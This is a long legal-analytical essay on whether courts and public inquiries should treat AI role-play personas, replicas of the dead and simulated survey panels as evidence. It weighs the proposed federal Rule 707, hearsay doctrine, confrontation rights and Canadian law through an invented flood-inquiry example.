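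Alcoff accepts that people may sometimes speak for others. If everyone spoke only for themselves, many abuses would go unmentioned, and she thinks refusing to speak for others can be a way of avoiding criticism. She asks would-be advocates to examine their motives, how their own position affects what they say, whether they are accountable for it, and what effects it is likely to have. A human advocate can meet these demands to some degree. The director of the charity can go back to the quarter, hear that she got something wrong and correct it at the next hearing. The persona can't be accountable to the residents, so the director would have to be accountable for what it says.

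The objection is weakest where the people concerned cannot speak, as with the dead, infants and people with advanced dementia. Their silence can favour the other side. Horcasitas claimed self-defence, and Pelkey could not give his own account of the confrontation. Pelkey's sister felt that the trial had misrepresented him. She had a real grievance, and telling her that people should speak for themselves would not have answered it.

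Institutions already deal with this by letting a named person speak about the one who is absent. A guardian speaks for a child, and relatives speak at a sentencing. When they say "she would have wanted", a listener can ask how they know. Often the absent person has also left words of their own. Even without the replica, the Phoenix court had a statement that Pelkey wrote, read by his brother, and real footage of him.

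The no-weight view is hardest to maintain when someone left a great deal of writing and nobody knew her well. Suppose the woman who drowned lived alone and wrote thousands of messages, more than any inquiry could read. A model might find that she had complained for years that she couldn't hear the siren from her street. The inquiry would be foolish to ignore those complaints because a model found them. But the chairman could then read them himself, and he would not need a persona with her face to tell him what she had written.

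## The case for treating it as expert opinion

An inquiry chairman can read a dead woman's messages himself, but not everything a language model learned from about how people in flooded towns behave, and some of the questions before him aren't answered in any document. Courts take such questions to experts, who usually weren't there either. The expert-opinion view puts role-play testimony in the same category. It holds that a persona's lack of memory and conscience doesn't matter, so long as the process that produces its words answers such questions correctly often enough and its sponsor can prove it.

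Such proof consists of measuring the likelihood ratio. In an invented example, a researcher gives a model the background papers from 200 past floods, removes every mention of a warning, and asks whether a siren sounded. The model answers "no" for 80 of the 100 floods where no siren sounded and for 20 of the 100 where one did, so the likelihood ratio of a "no" is 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4. If a new flood resembles the old ones, a "no" is evidence that no siren sounded, though weaker evidence than the word of the resident who was awake, which had a ratio of 6.

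### Roth's *Machine Testimony*

Much of the current form of this view comes from *Machine Testimony*, a 2017 Yale Law Journal article by Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley. She was writing about devices such as breath-alcohol testers and programs that interpret mixed DNA samples. Roth argued that when a prosecutor offers a program's conclusion that a mixture contains the defendant's DNA, the jury has to trust the program as a source, much as it would trust a person. Courts had treated such output as hearsay, as a physical object, or as a method used by a human expert, but none of these older categories gave jurors what they needed to decide whether to believe the machine.

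Roth described "black box dangers" alongside the dangers of hearsay. A machine may be designed to give false results, its output may be unclear, or its analysis may be unsound. The charity's flood resident persona could have any of these problems. One hostile adjective in the instructions could turn it against rebuilding. The statement "We won't go back" might mean never, or not until the council repairs the wall, and there is no speaker whose intention could settle which. The model may also have inferred residents' wishes from information about towns unlike this one.

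Roth discussed several remedies, including a reliability test for admissibility, standards for designing and operating machines, pretrial access for the opposing side, ways of impeaching a machine, and jury instructions. Federal rule-makers began with the reliability test.

### Proposed Rule 707

An expert who relies on a model already has to defend it under Rule 702, but other witnesses who present a model's output do not. A party whose expert might fail the test could therefore offer the output without the expert. Furman gives the example of facial recognition evidence from someone who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Jeffrey Bellin sees the same gap but would turn to the hearsay rule instead, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026).

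The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for public comment. The Standing Committee agreed in June 2025, and the proposal was published in August. The rule would apply when a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert and Rule 702 would have covered the same evidence from a witness. The judge could then admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The output of "simple scientific instruments" was exempt.

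The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that the phrase, taken literally, covers a computer printout. Roth preferred "computer-generated conclusions" (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). Her wording is better because it excludes documents that a machine only stores or prints.

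According to Lexvisio (2026), the American Bar Association called the rule redundant, arguing that the expert rules already handle sophisticated computer analysis. Those rules do when an expert testifies, but the committee wrote this one for cases where none does. Other critics feared that it would make AI evidence without an expert more common. Roth answered in a comment letter that "the status quo already allows this". She is right about the law, though a rule that explicitly allows such evidence may still encourage people to offer it.

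Commenters also disagreed about whether parties were already offering AI evidence without an expert. A witness at the January 2026 hearings had found no case in which a party did this with a generative model's conclusions. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already doing it with AI evidence, especially in criminal cases. Both could be right, since AI evidence includes facial recognition, which doesn't compose testimony.

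A more basic objection to the link with Rule 702 was that judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that suit algorithms. It appeared in testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) circulated before its 15 January hearing. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the link because AI output often functions like expert testimony. Separate standards would also mean, oddly, that the same output faced one test when an expert presented it and another when no expert did.

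On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. Its members preferred a redraft, but agreed that it would need another round of public comment and wanted technologists and lawyers to examine it first.

### The redraft, clause by clause

Clause (a) writes out Rule 702's four requirements instead of referring to them, and replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "a product of artificial intelligence". The clause omits Rule 702's opening words about a witness's qualifications, so a judge would not have to decide whether a model counts as a hydrologist.

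Clause (b) is a compromise over when to require an expert foundation, which is testimony from a qualified person that a system is reliable for the way it was used. Some commenters wanted to require this every time. Others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough, or that AI might one day validate itself. Under the redraft, the sponsor must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system "reliably produced the evidence". In "exceptional circumstances" the judge may rely on other proof, and the draft committee note mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies with a low rate of error.

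Clause (c) requires reasonable notice, so that the other side has a fair chance to respond. Clause (d) exempts facts that a court may accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them. Clause (e) uses the definition of AI in a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A language model fits this definition a little awkwardly, because it predicts words, while the sponsor wants the court to accept a conclusion about something else, such as what residents want. The sponsor's main task is to prove that good predictions of words yield good conclusions about residents.

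Under the draft note, a judge would usually consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, and whether its records allow someone to reproduce or audit the output. The judge would also consider whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have had access to the system. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should in most cases find its reliability unproven. The sponsor can overcome this with an expert who describes how the system was trained and cites validation studies that show few errors. Nobody can yet fully explain why a language model wrote one sentence and not another, so sponsors of personas would depend heavily on that exception.

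The redraft also has a gap that affects personas. It applies only to evidence that Rule 702 would govern if a witness gave it. A real resident who says she heard no siren is an ordinary eyewitness, so a persona's "I heard no siren" arguably falls outside the rule. A sensible judge would treat the statement as an inference the model drew from text, whatever part the model was playing. The committee could close the gap with a sentence in the note.

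The promised examination came at a meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, describes an opening panel on deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings that someone passes off as real. The committee has a separate draft rule for deepfakes, which raise a different problem from role-play testimony because an honest sponsor of such testimony admits that a machine made it. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules, amid worries about burdens on litigators and how to define AI. The parent committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*. Even if the rule-makers revive Rule 707, they will need new comments, so on the usual timetable it could hardly take effect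 before December 2029.

Rule 702 remains the test in federal court, and a public inquiry can use it too. The results vary considerably between kinds of persona.

### A replica of the drowned woman

Suppose the drowned woman's family tells the inquiry that a warning siren would have saved her. The council replies that she would have stayed at home anyway. The family then offers a statement from a replica built from her messages: "I would have left at once."

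Experts sometimes give opinions on similar questions. In *Jackson v. State* (1989), a Florida appeals court upheld the use of a "psychological autopsy", in which a psychiatrist reconstructed the state of mind of a teenage girl who had killed herself. A person's death therefore does not automatically rule out expert opinion on their state of mind.

To be sufficient, the data would have to include writing that bears on how she responded to danger. Ten messages she sent during earlier flood warnings would be more useful than ten thousand about her garden. The family would also have to supply the complete set, including any message in which she said she was ignoring the latest warning.

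Nobody can check the method on the woman herself, so a researcher would have to check it on other people. The researcher could build replicas of several hundred people in flood-prone towns from messages they sent before a warning, ask each replica whether it would leave, and compare the answers with what those people did. High accuracy alone would be little evidence that the method works, because if 70% of people leave when warned, a method that predicts "leave" for everybody is right 70% of the time. That method predicts "leave" just as often for people who stay as for people who go, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

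To apply the method reliably, the family would have to use the model and instructions that the researcher tested, supply a similar amount and kind of writing, and disclose every run. An expert could then testify that the replica's answer was "leave" in, say, 83 runs out of 100, and that 75% of the people with similar scores in the study had left. That testimony would help the inquiry, but hearing from the replica itself would add nothing to it. Few families could pay for the study, though a company that sells replicas might.

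### A simulated hydrologist

The council offers an expert persona, which states that the water rose too fast for any warning to have mattered. If someone at the council has only typed in the question, the model has no facts about this river on this night. A well-founded answer would require the rainfall record, the gauge readings, a survey of the ground and some evidence of whether debris had blocked the bridge.

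The method could be good. Current models can work as agents, so a model with those data might set up a hydraulic simulation, which calculates the depth of water at each point over time, and save the code and inputs. A hydrologist could then rerun it and change the assumptions. The evidence would rest on the simulation, and would be just as good if nobody had told the model to speak as a hydrologist.

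Without a simulation, the council would be relying on the model's unaided judgement, and would need to show that such judgements had been accurate about how fast the water rose in other floods. These should preferably be floods later than the training text, which may otherwise contain the answers. A high score on a hydrology examination would not be enough, because many people who could pass it would be poor judges of one river at night.

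Applying the method reliably depends on details such as the width of the channel and when the bridge blocked. A human hydrologist might visit the site and notice that the survey is out of date. The council would do best to hire one to check the model's work and adopt it as her own opinion. She would have to understand it well enough to defend it, which some experts who used chatbots in their reports could not do. The inquiry would then receive ordinary expert evidence, prepared with a powerful tool.

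### A persona panel in place of a survey

The charity's claim that 62% of residents oppose returning best fits the expert-opinion view, because courts have long accepted surveys and have worked out when to trust them. According to Shari Diamond's *Reference Guide on Survey Research*, in the 2011 edition of the handbook for federal judges, a survey must cover the right population and question people who represent it. The questions must be clear and not leading. Interviewers need training and ideally should not know who is paying for the survey or why. The expert must report the data accurately and analyse them by accepted statistical methods. Diamond also considers people who did not respond, and whether respondents with no opinion could say so instead of guessing.

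Some of these conditions carry over to a panel with little change. The charity can define the population as the 2,000 adults who lived in the quarter on the night of the flood. An opponent can inspect the questions for slant, and should also inspect the descriptions of the personas, since a phrase like "still shaken by the flood" can bias the answers as much as a leading question. Other conditions lose their purpose. A panel's lack of refusals is no advantage, because the model has answered for people who might have declined or been undecided.

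The real break comes with sampling. When a pollster picks residents at random, every resident has a known chance of selection, and this lets her calculate a margin of error without any theory of how residents think. A panel can copy the quarter's mix of ages and incomes exactly and still have no such link to the people who live there. The usual formula gives a margin of about 3 percentage points for 62% of 1,000 personas, and about 0.3 points for 100,000. Those margins describe how precisely the charity has measured the model. If the model overstates opposition by 8 points, it will still do so after 100,000 runs:

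typical error = √(bias² + p(1 − p)/n)

With a bias of 8 points, the typical error is about 8.1 points for 1,000 personas and 8.0 for 100,000. An expert who quoted the smaller margin as if it applied to residents would overstate what the method can show.

A useful margin of error has to come from comparing panels with real surveys. Suppose researchers had run the same kind of panel for 40 other flooded towns, and its errors, measured against good local surveys, averaged zero with a standard deviation of 9 points. The 62% would then carry a margin of about 18 points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 80%. That is a poor estimate of the percentage, but a chairman with no prior view could still put the chance that a majority opposes returning at about 91%. A panel with such a record would deserve some weight, though whether panels do this well is a question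 for research on how closely simulated people match real ones.

For the charity's panel, sufficient data would be an accurate profile of the quarter and comparison surveys that nobody had used to adjust the panel. A reliable method would have a published record of errors on similar questions. A reliable application would use the same model and wording as the comparisons, and the expert would report the margin of error from those comparisons.

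In court, Rule 703 lets an expert base an opinion on inadmissible material only if experts in the field would reasonably rely on that kind of material. A pollster can rely on what residents told her interviewers under this rule. The sponsor of a persona panel would have to persuade a judge that survey researchers reasonably rely on simulated answers in place of real ones.

### Whether reliability carries over to a new question

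All these tests use a model's accuracy on questions with known answers to estimate its accuracy on a question whose answer nobody knows. Critics can object that a good record on national opinion polls shows little about how accurately a model can describe views in one district of a town after a flood. The polls covered familiar subjects, and their results may have been in the model's training data.

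In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of expert evidence because of a gap of this kind. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed chemicals called PCBs that he had been exposed to at work. His experts relied in part on studies of infant mice injected with massive doses. The Court said that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion", and such a gap can exist even when the studies are sound research on mice.

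Defenders of model testimony reply that human experts also testify on questions they haven't been tested on. A hydrologist, for example, has never been tested on the particular river and night in dispute. If a court demanded proof of accuracy on the exact question before it, it would have to know the answer already, and no expert could testify. Courts have also accepted human experts on much weaker evidence of accuracy. An Illinois court approved fingerprint evidence in *People v. Jennings* in 1911, and the first large study of how often American fingerprint examiners make mistakes appeared a century later.

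This reply defeats the demand for certainty, but it doesn't show that models and people should be treated alike. Courts know from long experience roughly which human abilities go together. An engineer who can calculate the flow in one valley can usually do it in the next, and will often say so when a case is outside her field. Nobody has comparable experience with language models. Rewording an instruction can change a persona's answers, and an instruction to stay in character may make the model less likely to answer "I don't know". A validation study therefore applies only to the model and instructions tested, and an update to either may require a new study.

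Models can be tested more extensively than human experts, an advantage critics tend to overlook. A researcher can ask a model a thousand questions in an afternoon, including many close to the one in dispute, and no human expert would agree to that. So the objection counts most against a sponsor who could have run tests close to the case and didn't. A court took this approach to software in the 2016 New York murder trial of Oral Hillary. Prosecutors wanted to use results from the DNA program STRmix. Studies elsewhere supported the program, but the judge excluded the results because the local crime laboratory had not validated it for its own work.

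The draft note's phrase "sufficiently similar" doesn't specify how similar the comparison cases must be, so that remains a matter of judgement. A sponsor could pick the 40 flooded towns where the panel did best. The inquiry should ask who chose the comparison cases and whether they did so before seeing the results.

With a panel, the charity can also avoid much of the leap by measuring the error in the town itself. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) sets out the statistics. Suppose the charity builds a persona for each of the 2,000 residents, and 62% of the personas oppose returning. It then interviews 200 residents chosen at random. Of these residents, 49% are opposed, compared with 60% of their personas. The panel overstated opposition by 11 points in this sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole quarter is 62 − 11 = 51%.

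The correction works even if the model is poor, but a poor model adds almost no precision. The 200 interviews alone would give a margin of error of about 7 points. If the personas match their own residents 87% of the time, the combined margin falls to about 5 points. If they match 75% of the time, it hardly falls at all.

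## The case for treating it as hearsay

The expert-opinion view suits a charity that can hire a statistician and interview 200 residents. But much model output will reach deciding bodies more casually, when a witness repeats what a chatbot told her. The hearsay view applies the law's existing rule for witnesses who repeat what somebody else told them. It treats a persona's words as second-hand statements, which a body should disregard unless something about their origin makes them trustworthy.

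### The gap in the American rules

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes treating AI output as hearsay in *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*, forthcoming in the Harvard Law Review. According to the abstract that Legal Theory Blog published in October 2026, Bellin thinks American evidence rules are already mostly adequate for AI. The exception is when a non-expert witness presents a model's output, a gap that Rule 707 was meant to fill. Bellin's example is a crime victim or police officer who tells the court that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, which no existing rule clearly forbids.

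Such testimony could get past every rule. The officer has personal knowledge of the reply on her screen. She is not offering an opinion of her own, so the limits on opinion evidence do not clearly apply. A printout of the reply is authentic because it is what she says it is. The reply is not hearsay because the rules define a declarant as a person. A judge could still find it irrelevant or unfairly prejudicial, but that would depend on the judge and the case. If a retired detective had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would normally have barred her from repeating it in her testimony.

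Bellin would widen the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, which would make them inadmissible unless an exception applied. The wider definition would also cover statements by a persona that talks like an eyewitness, which the redraft of Rule 707 arguably does not cover.

### Why a machine is not a declarant

The leading case is the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Washington* (2007). Police stopped Dwonne Washington for driving too slowly, and a laboratory tested his blood. Three technicians ran the sample through a gas chromatograph, which printed about 20 pages of data. The laboratory's director, who had not seen the blood, testified that it contained alcohol and the drug PCP. Washington argued that the director was repeating the absent technicians' statements.

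The majority held that the technicians had made no statement about the blood, because the result came from the machine and under the federal rules only a person can make a hearsay statement. The technicians could only have pointed to the printout, as the director did. Judge Michael dissented. He considered the results the technicians' statements, because a technician has to calibrate the instrument, draw off the right amount of blood, avoid contaminating it and monitor the test. He would have exempted only output that a computer produces with no human help.

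The Ninth Circuit made a finer distinction in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). The defendant said that agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. The government answered with a Google Earth image showing a marker, labelled with the agent's GPS coordinates, north of the border. The court said that a marker placed and labelled by hand would be "classic hearsay", like an X on a treasure map, but that a marker the program places from typed coordinates is not. Nobody at trial had explained how this marker was placed, so the judges typed in the coordinates themselves and got an identical one.

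That check would not work well on the flood persona, since a chairman who typed in the charity's question might get a different answer. In a footnote, the *Washington* majority contrasted a telephone, which transmits what its user says, with a chromatograph, which derives its data from the sample. The persona falls between the two. When it repeats what a resident told an interviewer, it resembles a telephone that transmits imperfectly. When it composes an answer from patterns in its training text, it is more like a chromatograph that prints a result without testing a blood sample.

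Internet Cases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?* suggests that output that reorganises what people told the model is probably still hearsay, while output from statistical patterns alone may fall outside the rule. California law makes the same distinction, which the Daily Journal's *AI-generated evidence in California courts* calls a "hearsay paradox". The rule is therefore more likely to exclude a persona's testimony when it faithfully repeats what a resident said than when it is made up.

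The courts in *Washington* and *Lizarraga-Tirado* accepted that machines can be wrong, but left errors to the rules on authentication, which require the party offering the evidence to show that the machine works and that the data fed into it were accurate. These rules suit a blood test, which can be calibrated against a known standard, but no such standard exists for a persona of a flood survivor.

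### The objection about cross-examination

The federal rules committee rejected the hearsay approach in one sentence of its May 2026 report. Furman explains that the hearsay rule probably does not apply, because the law's remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

Taken literally, this argument would also exempt a dead man's statements from the hearsay rule, since nobody can cross-examine him either. Yet the rule applies to those statements, and the main reason to keep them out is that he cannot be questioned. Roth's *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* groups machine output with absent declarants, as sources whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose. In its own draft note, the committee also borrows from hearsay law, suggesting that an opponent might attack AI output by showing earlier inconsistent answers, "akin to Rule 806",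 the rule for attacking an absent declarant's credibility.

A better version of the objection is that excluding a machine's statements may not produce a better witness. Excluding the shopkeeper's report of what his brother said gives the party a reason to bring the brother, but with a machine there may be nobody to bring. The Seventh Circuit, in an opinion on FindLaw, asked "how could one cross-examine a gas chromatograph?" and concluded that bringing laboratory equipment into court would help no one. That reasoning is persuasive for chromatographs, but if the inquiry refused to hear the flood persona, the charity could bring some of the thirty people it interviewed, and the inquiry would be better informed. Language models, unlike chromatographs, can also answer questions, and experimenters have studied how much such questioning reveals.

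The exceptions are a more serious difficulty for Bellin. The hearsay rules developed around human speech, as a post on Pace University's advocacy blog notes, and several of the exceptions rest on how people behave. The one for excited utterances exists because a startled person has little time to make things up. A model can produce "Oh God, it's under the door and there was no siren" without being startled. A replica of the drowned woman could also imitate a dying declaration, which courts admit in some cases on the theory that people who believe they are dying tend to tell the truth. A judge who looked only at the wording would admit some of the least trustworthy output, though a careful judge would notice that the reasons for these exceptions don't apply to a model.

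Other exceptions would work better, such as the one for business records, which could admit an automatic fraud alert that a bank generates every day and relies on. That exception would not help the charity, which made its persona for the inquiry. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as a business record because the report's main use was in litigation.

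That would leave the residual exception in Rule 807, which requires sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness and a statement more probative than any other evidence the party could get with reasonable effort. A sponsor would try to show trustworthiness with validation studies, which Rule 702 would also require. Bellin's approach therefore often requires the same evidence as the expert approach, but it excludes the testimony by default. It also usefully makes the court consider whether the sponsor could have brought something better, as the charity could have.

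English law is already wider in civil cases, where the Civil Evidence Act 1995 defines a statement as any representation of fact or opinion, "however made", which on its face could include a model's. *Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted* (Zhou, 2025) applies the hearsay rule in the Criminal Justice Act 2003 to chatbots, but that rule covers only representations made by a person. Under section 129 of the same Act, if the accuracy of a machine's representation depends on information from a person, a party can use the representation only after proving that the information was accurate. For the flood persona, this would mean proving what the residents said and that they were right, which would make the persona unnecessary.

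### Four links behind one sentence

If the charity's notes do mention the siren, the persona's "no siren sounded" came through a chain of at least four links: a resident who was there, an interviewer who wrote down what she said, the model that turned the notes into an answer, and the sponsor who chose which answer to present. If the information came from the press folder, the chain also includes a reporter and perhaps an editor.

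American courts call this hearsay within hearsay, and Rule 805 requires an exception for each layer. The model would count as a layer under Bellin's definition but not under *Washington*. The sponsor's part is different because the charity's director can explain it at the hearing.

Information can be lost at every link. In the earlier example, the report from the resident who was awake that night had a likelihood ratio of 6. The table traces her report to the hearing, using invented error rates.

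| Link | What goes wrong | Likelihood ratio of "no siren" |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | She may miss the siren because of the rain | 6.0 |
| Interviewer | 5 notes in 100 record the opposite of what she said | 4.6 |
| Model | 20 runs in 100 ignore the notes and give a stock answer, which is "no siren" 70% of the time | 2.9 |
| Sponsor | The charity makes ten runs and presents one that answers "no siren" | 1.2 |

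The last step weakens the evidence most, but the charity could undo it by disclosing all ten runs. The chairman could then infer almost exactly what the notes said, though reading them would be faster, and the ratio would return to about 4.6.

The table understates the problem in one way, because it follows a single resident, while a composite persona blends thirty. One resident may have been awake at an upstairs window and another asleep in a cellar, and the persona can report the second resident's failure to hear anything with the first one's confidence. No person made the resulting statement, and none of the thirty could correct it from memory.

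### Weighing it under the Civil Evidence Act

English civil courts no longer exclude evidence because it is hearsay. Section 4 of the 1995 Act directs the court to consider anything that bears on the evidence's reliability, and lists six matters in particular. The Act doesn't bind inquests or inquiries. But *Law Sheet No. 4* (2020), the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance for coroners, suggests that they may find the list helpful, and an inquiry chairman could use it in the same way. The six matters apply to the persona's sentence about the siren as follows.

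- Could the party reasonably have produced the person who made the original statement? The charity knows thirty residents, and most could presumably attend. This counts heavily against the persona. It would not count against a replica of the drowned woman, although her family could still produce her messages.

- Did that person make the statement at the time of the events? The date that matters is the date of the interview. Notes from the following week deserve more weight than notes from the following year. The persona may describe the water in the present tense, but that adds nothing.

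- Is it multiple hearsay? It is, with a model among the links.

- Did anyone involved have a motive to conceal or misrepresent? Residents may be suing the council, and the charity may have campaigned against rebuilding. The model has no stake.

- Was the original statement edited, or made with someone else's help or for a particular purpose? The charity selected the material, the model rewrote it, and both did so for the inquiry.

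- Do the circumstances suggest an attempt to prevent proper evaluation? They would if the charity withheld the notes, the instructions or the unused runs.

The lack of a motive to lie is less reassuring in a model than in a human witness. People with no reason to lie mostly report what they remember, but a model has no memories to report and may produce a false answer simply because it is a probable one. Training can also leave a model inclined to agree with its questioner. A chairman should therefore give the persona little credit for being disinterested, but should still count the charity's interests against it.

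Editing can count slightly in the persona's favour. When a solicitor helps a witness write a statement, usually nobody outside the room knows who chose which words. The charity can keep its instructions and every output, so an opponent can find distortion more easily by comparing them with the notes line by line, but only if the charity hands everything over.

The charity may have a good reason not to. Some residents may have spoken on condition that nobody learned their names, perhaps because the council is their landlord. A composite persona would protect them, and the chairman shouldn't suspect the charity of hiding anything. But he still couldn't check the statement, and the charity's good reason wouldn't make it more reliable. Anonymised extracts from the interviews would protect the residents nearly as well and would let him read their own words instead of a model's.

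The list works less well for the claim about what most residents want. None of its six matters concerns a measured error rate, so a well-tested persona panel could do badly on nearly all of them and still be informative. Ordinary surveys also consist of out-of-court statements, but American courts often admit them under the hearsay exception for a speaker's present state of mind, which covers a respondent who says "I don't want to go back." A persona has no such wish, so its sponsor would have to rely on the rules for expert evidence, which are better suited to judging a method.

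### When the state is prosecuting

The Sixth Amendment gives the accused in an American criminal case, but not the parties to a civil one, the right to confront "the witnesses against him". In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors had played a recorded police interview with the defendant's wife, who did not testify. The Supreme Court held that the prosecution may not use an absent witness's testimonial statement unless the witness is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine her. A statement is testimonial, roughly, if its main purpose was to establish past facts for a prosecution. Before *Crawford*, a judge could admit such statements after finding them reliable. The Court ended that practice because the Constitution requires reliability to be tested "in the crucible of cross-examination".

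In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court closed a way around the rule. Elizabeth Rast, a laboratory analyst, had tested substances that police found with Jason Smith, but she left the laboratory before the trial. The state called another analyst, Greggory Longoni, who had done none of the testing. He described Rast's notes and then gave the same conclusions as his "independent opinion". Arizona's courts allowed this on the theory that the notes only explained his reasoning. The Supreme Court disagreed because the notes could support Longoni's opinion only if they were true. It did not decide whether they were testimonial. Furman reports that lower courts have since split over whether an expert may even rely on such a report without reciting it, and that most seem to think not.

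Suppose prosecutors charge the council's flood manager with manslaughter for letting the siren fail. They build a persona from residents' statements to the police and present the jury with its answer that no siren sounded. Those statements are testimonial, and the persona's answer is useful only if they were true. By the reasoning in *Smith*, the manager should still have the right to question the residents, even though their statements have passed through a model. It would not be enough that he could have summoned them himself, because the prosecution in a criminal trial has to produce its own witnesses. In *Perales*, the claimant's failure to summon the doctors did count against him, but that was a benefits case.

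The constitutional right to confront witnesses gives the weakest protection against the worst evidence, which is an answer the model invented from its training text. In that case there may be no absent human witness to confront, and under *Washington* the model is not a witness. Bellin's amendment would exclude the answer under evidence law unless an exception applied. It would not by itself extend the constitutional right, because *Smith* also holds that evidence rules do not determine the right's scope. Only the defendant has this right, so it would not stop the manager from offering a persona of his own.

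### Necessity and reliability in Canada

Canadian courts still ask whether hearsay is reliable enough to admit, a test the US Supreme Court abandoned in *Crawford*. Under their "principled approach", they can admit hearsay that fits no traditional exception if it is both necessary and reliable. In *R v Khelawon* (2006), an elderly man had told police on video that the manager of his retirement home had beaten him, and he died before the trial. His death made the video necessary, but the Supreme Court of Canada excluded it because nobody could cross-examine him and the circumstances did not make up for that.

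*Khelawon* set out two ways to show reliability. Either there are adequate substitutes for testing the statement in court, such as an oath, a video recording and some earlier cross-examination, or the circumstances make the statement trustworthy in itself. *R v Bradshaw* (2017) narrowed the second. Roy Thielen told police that he and Robert Bradshaw had committed two murders, re-enacted them on video and then refused to testify against Bradshaw. The trial judge admitted the video partly because other evidence fitted it. The Supreme Court held that supporting evidence helps only if, taken with the circumstances, it shows that the only likely explanation for the statement is that it is true or accurate. A judge must first consider other explanations, even speculative ones, and Thielen had an obvious motive to shift blame.

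The flood persona does not meet the necessity requirement as long as the residents can testify. A replica of the drowned woman might meet it, at least on points that her messages don't cover, but the model has the least information about those points.

*Bradshaw* is most useful for preventing a mistake that a chairman could easily make, which is to trust a persona more because other evidence supports one of its statements. Suppose a persona says that no siren sounded on the night of the flood, and the siren's maintenance log then turns up and shows that the battery was dead that night. But this doesn't rule out the other likely explanation for the persona's answer, which is that failed warnings are common in disaster stories. The log raises the odds that the siren failed but leaves the likelihood ratio for the persona's statement at 1. The chairman should believe the log but give the persona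 no more credit on the next point than it had before.

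## The case for using it to raise questions but not to settle them

A maintenance log could settle whether the siren sounded, but only if somebody thinks to ask for it. Suppose the inquiry has spent a month on the height of the flood wall and nobody has mentioned a siren. The charity's persona then produces a statement that no siren sounded. The statement is still worthless as evidence, because the model would have produced it whether or not a siren sounded. But it prompts counsel to the inquiry, the lawyer who gathers evidence for the chairman, to ask the council whether the quarter had a siren, and counsel receives the log the next day.

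Some people would confine role-play testimony to raising questions. A persona may suggest what to ask, whom to call and what everyone has overlooked, but the body must rest its findings on other evidence. This blunt rule would waste information from a persona panel with a known margin of error, which could support a finding. However, few sponsors will have such a panel, and any sponsor can offer leads.

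A lead is a reason to look for something, and a finding is a conclusion that the body states as fact. Whether a lead is worth following depends on a simple sum:

value of following a lead = q × V − c

Here q is the chance that the check turns up something the inquiry would otherwise have missed, V is what that would be worth, and c is the cost of checking. A statement with a likelihood ratio of 1 gives counsel no reason to change her beliefs, but it can still be worth checking because it changes where she looks. Even a very reliable statement may not be worth checking if she has already checked it.

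Requesting the log takes an hour, so even a poor lead justifies it. But a model can produce 500 leads in an afternoon, and at half a day each, they would take one investigator about a year to follow up. Counsel has to choose among them, and she cannot infer q from a persona's confident tone.

People can judge an argument, like a lead, without trusting its source. If the persona argues that the night shift at the bakery had the doors open and would have heard a siren, the chairman can find out from other people whether the bakery was working that night and how far the sound carries.

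In October 2026, South Korean politicians on both sides of a dispute cited Google's chatbot Gemini as an authority. President Lee Jae Myung wanted the heads of two investigative agencies to attend cabinet meetings, and opponents said this would compromise the agencies' independence. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that Lee posted Gemini answers according to which keeping them out contradicted the law placing the agencies under the president's authority. Opposition politicians then produced Gemini answers that favoured their side. One of them, Yoon Sang-hyun, told a parliamentary audit that, according to Gemini, regular attendance was inappropriate. Another accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question".

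The answers may not conflict, since an agency can be legally under the president and still look less independent when its chief sits at the cabinet table. Lee's answer at least cited a statute, which anyone can read instead of relying on Gemini's opinion of it. Yoon reported only one line, so the audit had nothing to check. Yoon could have put the reasons behind the answer to a constitutional lawyer or to the agency's chief.

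### Anonymous tips

Police have long had to act on statements from people they cannot question. In *Alabama v. White* (1990), an anonymous caller said that Vanessa White would leave a certain flat in a brown Plymouth estate car, drive to a named motel and have cocaine with her. Officers watched her set off, followed her and stopped her just short of the motel. The U.S. Supreme Court called it a close case but upheld the stop because police had confirmed the movements they saw against the tip. It held that the tip alone would not have been enough. The drugs officers then found were the evidence against her.

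*Florida v. J.L.* (2000) reached the opposite result. A caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Police found a teenager in a plaid shirt there, searched him and found a gun. The Court unanimously held the search unlawful, because accurately describing what anyone at the bus stop could see did not show that the caller knew about a concealed gun.

The flood persona resembles the second caller. It can accurately describe the steep lanes and the smell of the brewery because both are in the press folder. A listener who recognises these details may assume that it also knows about the siren.

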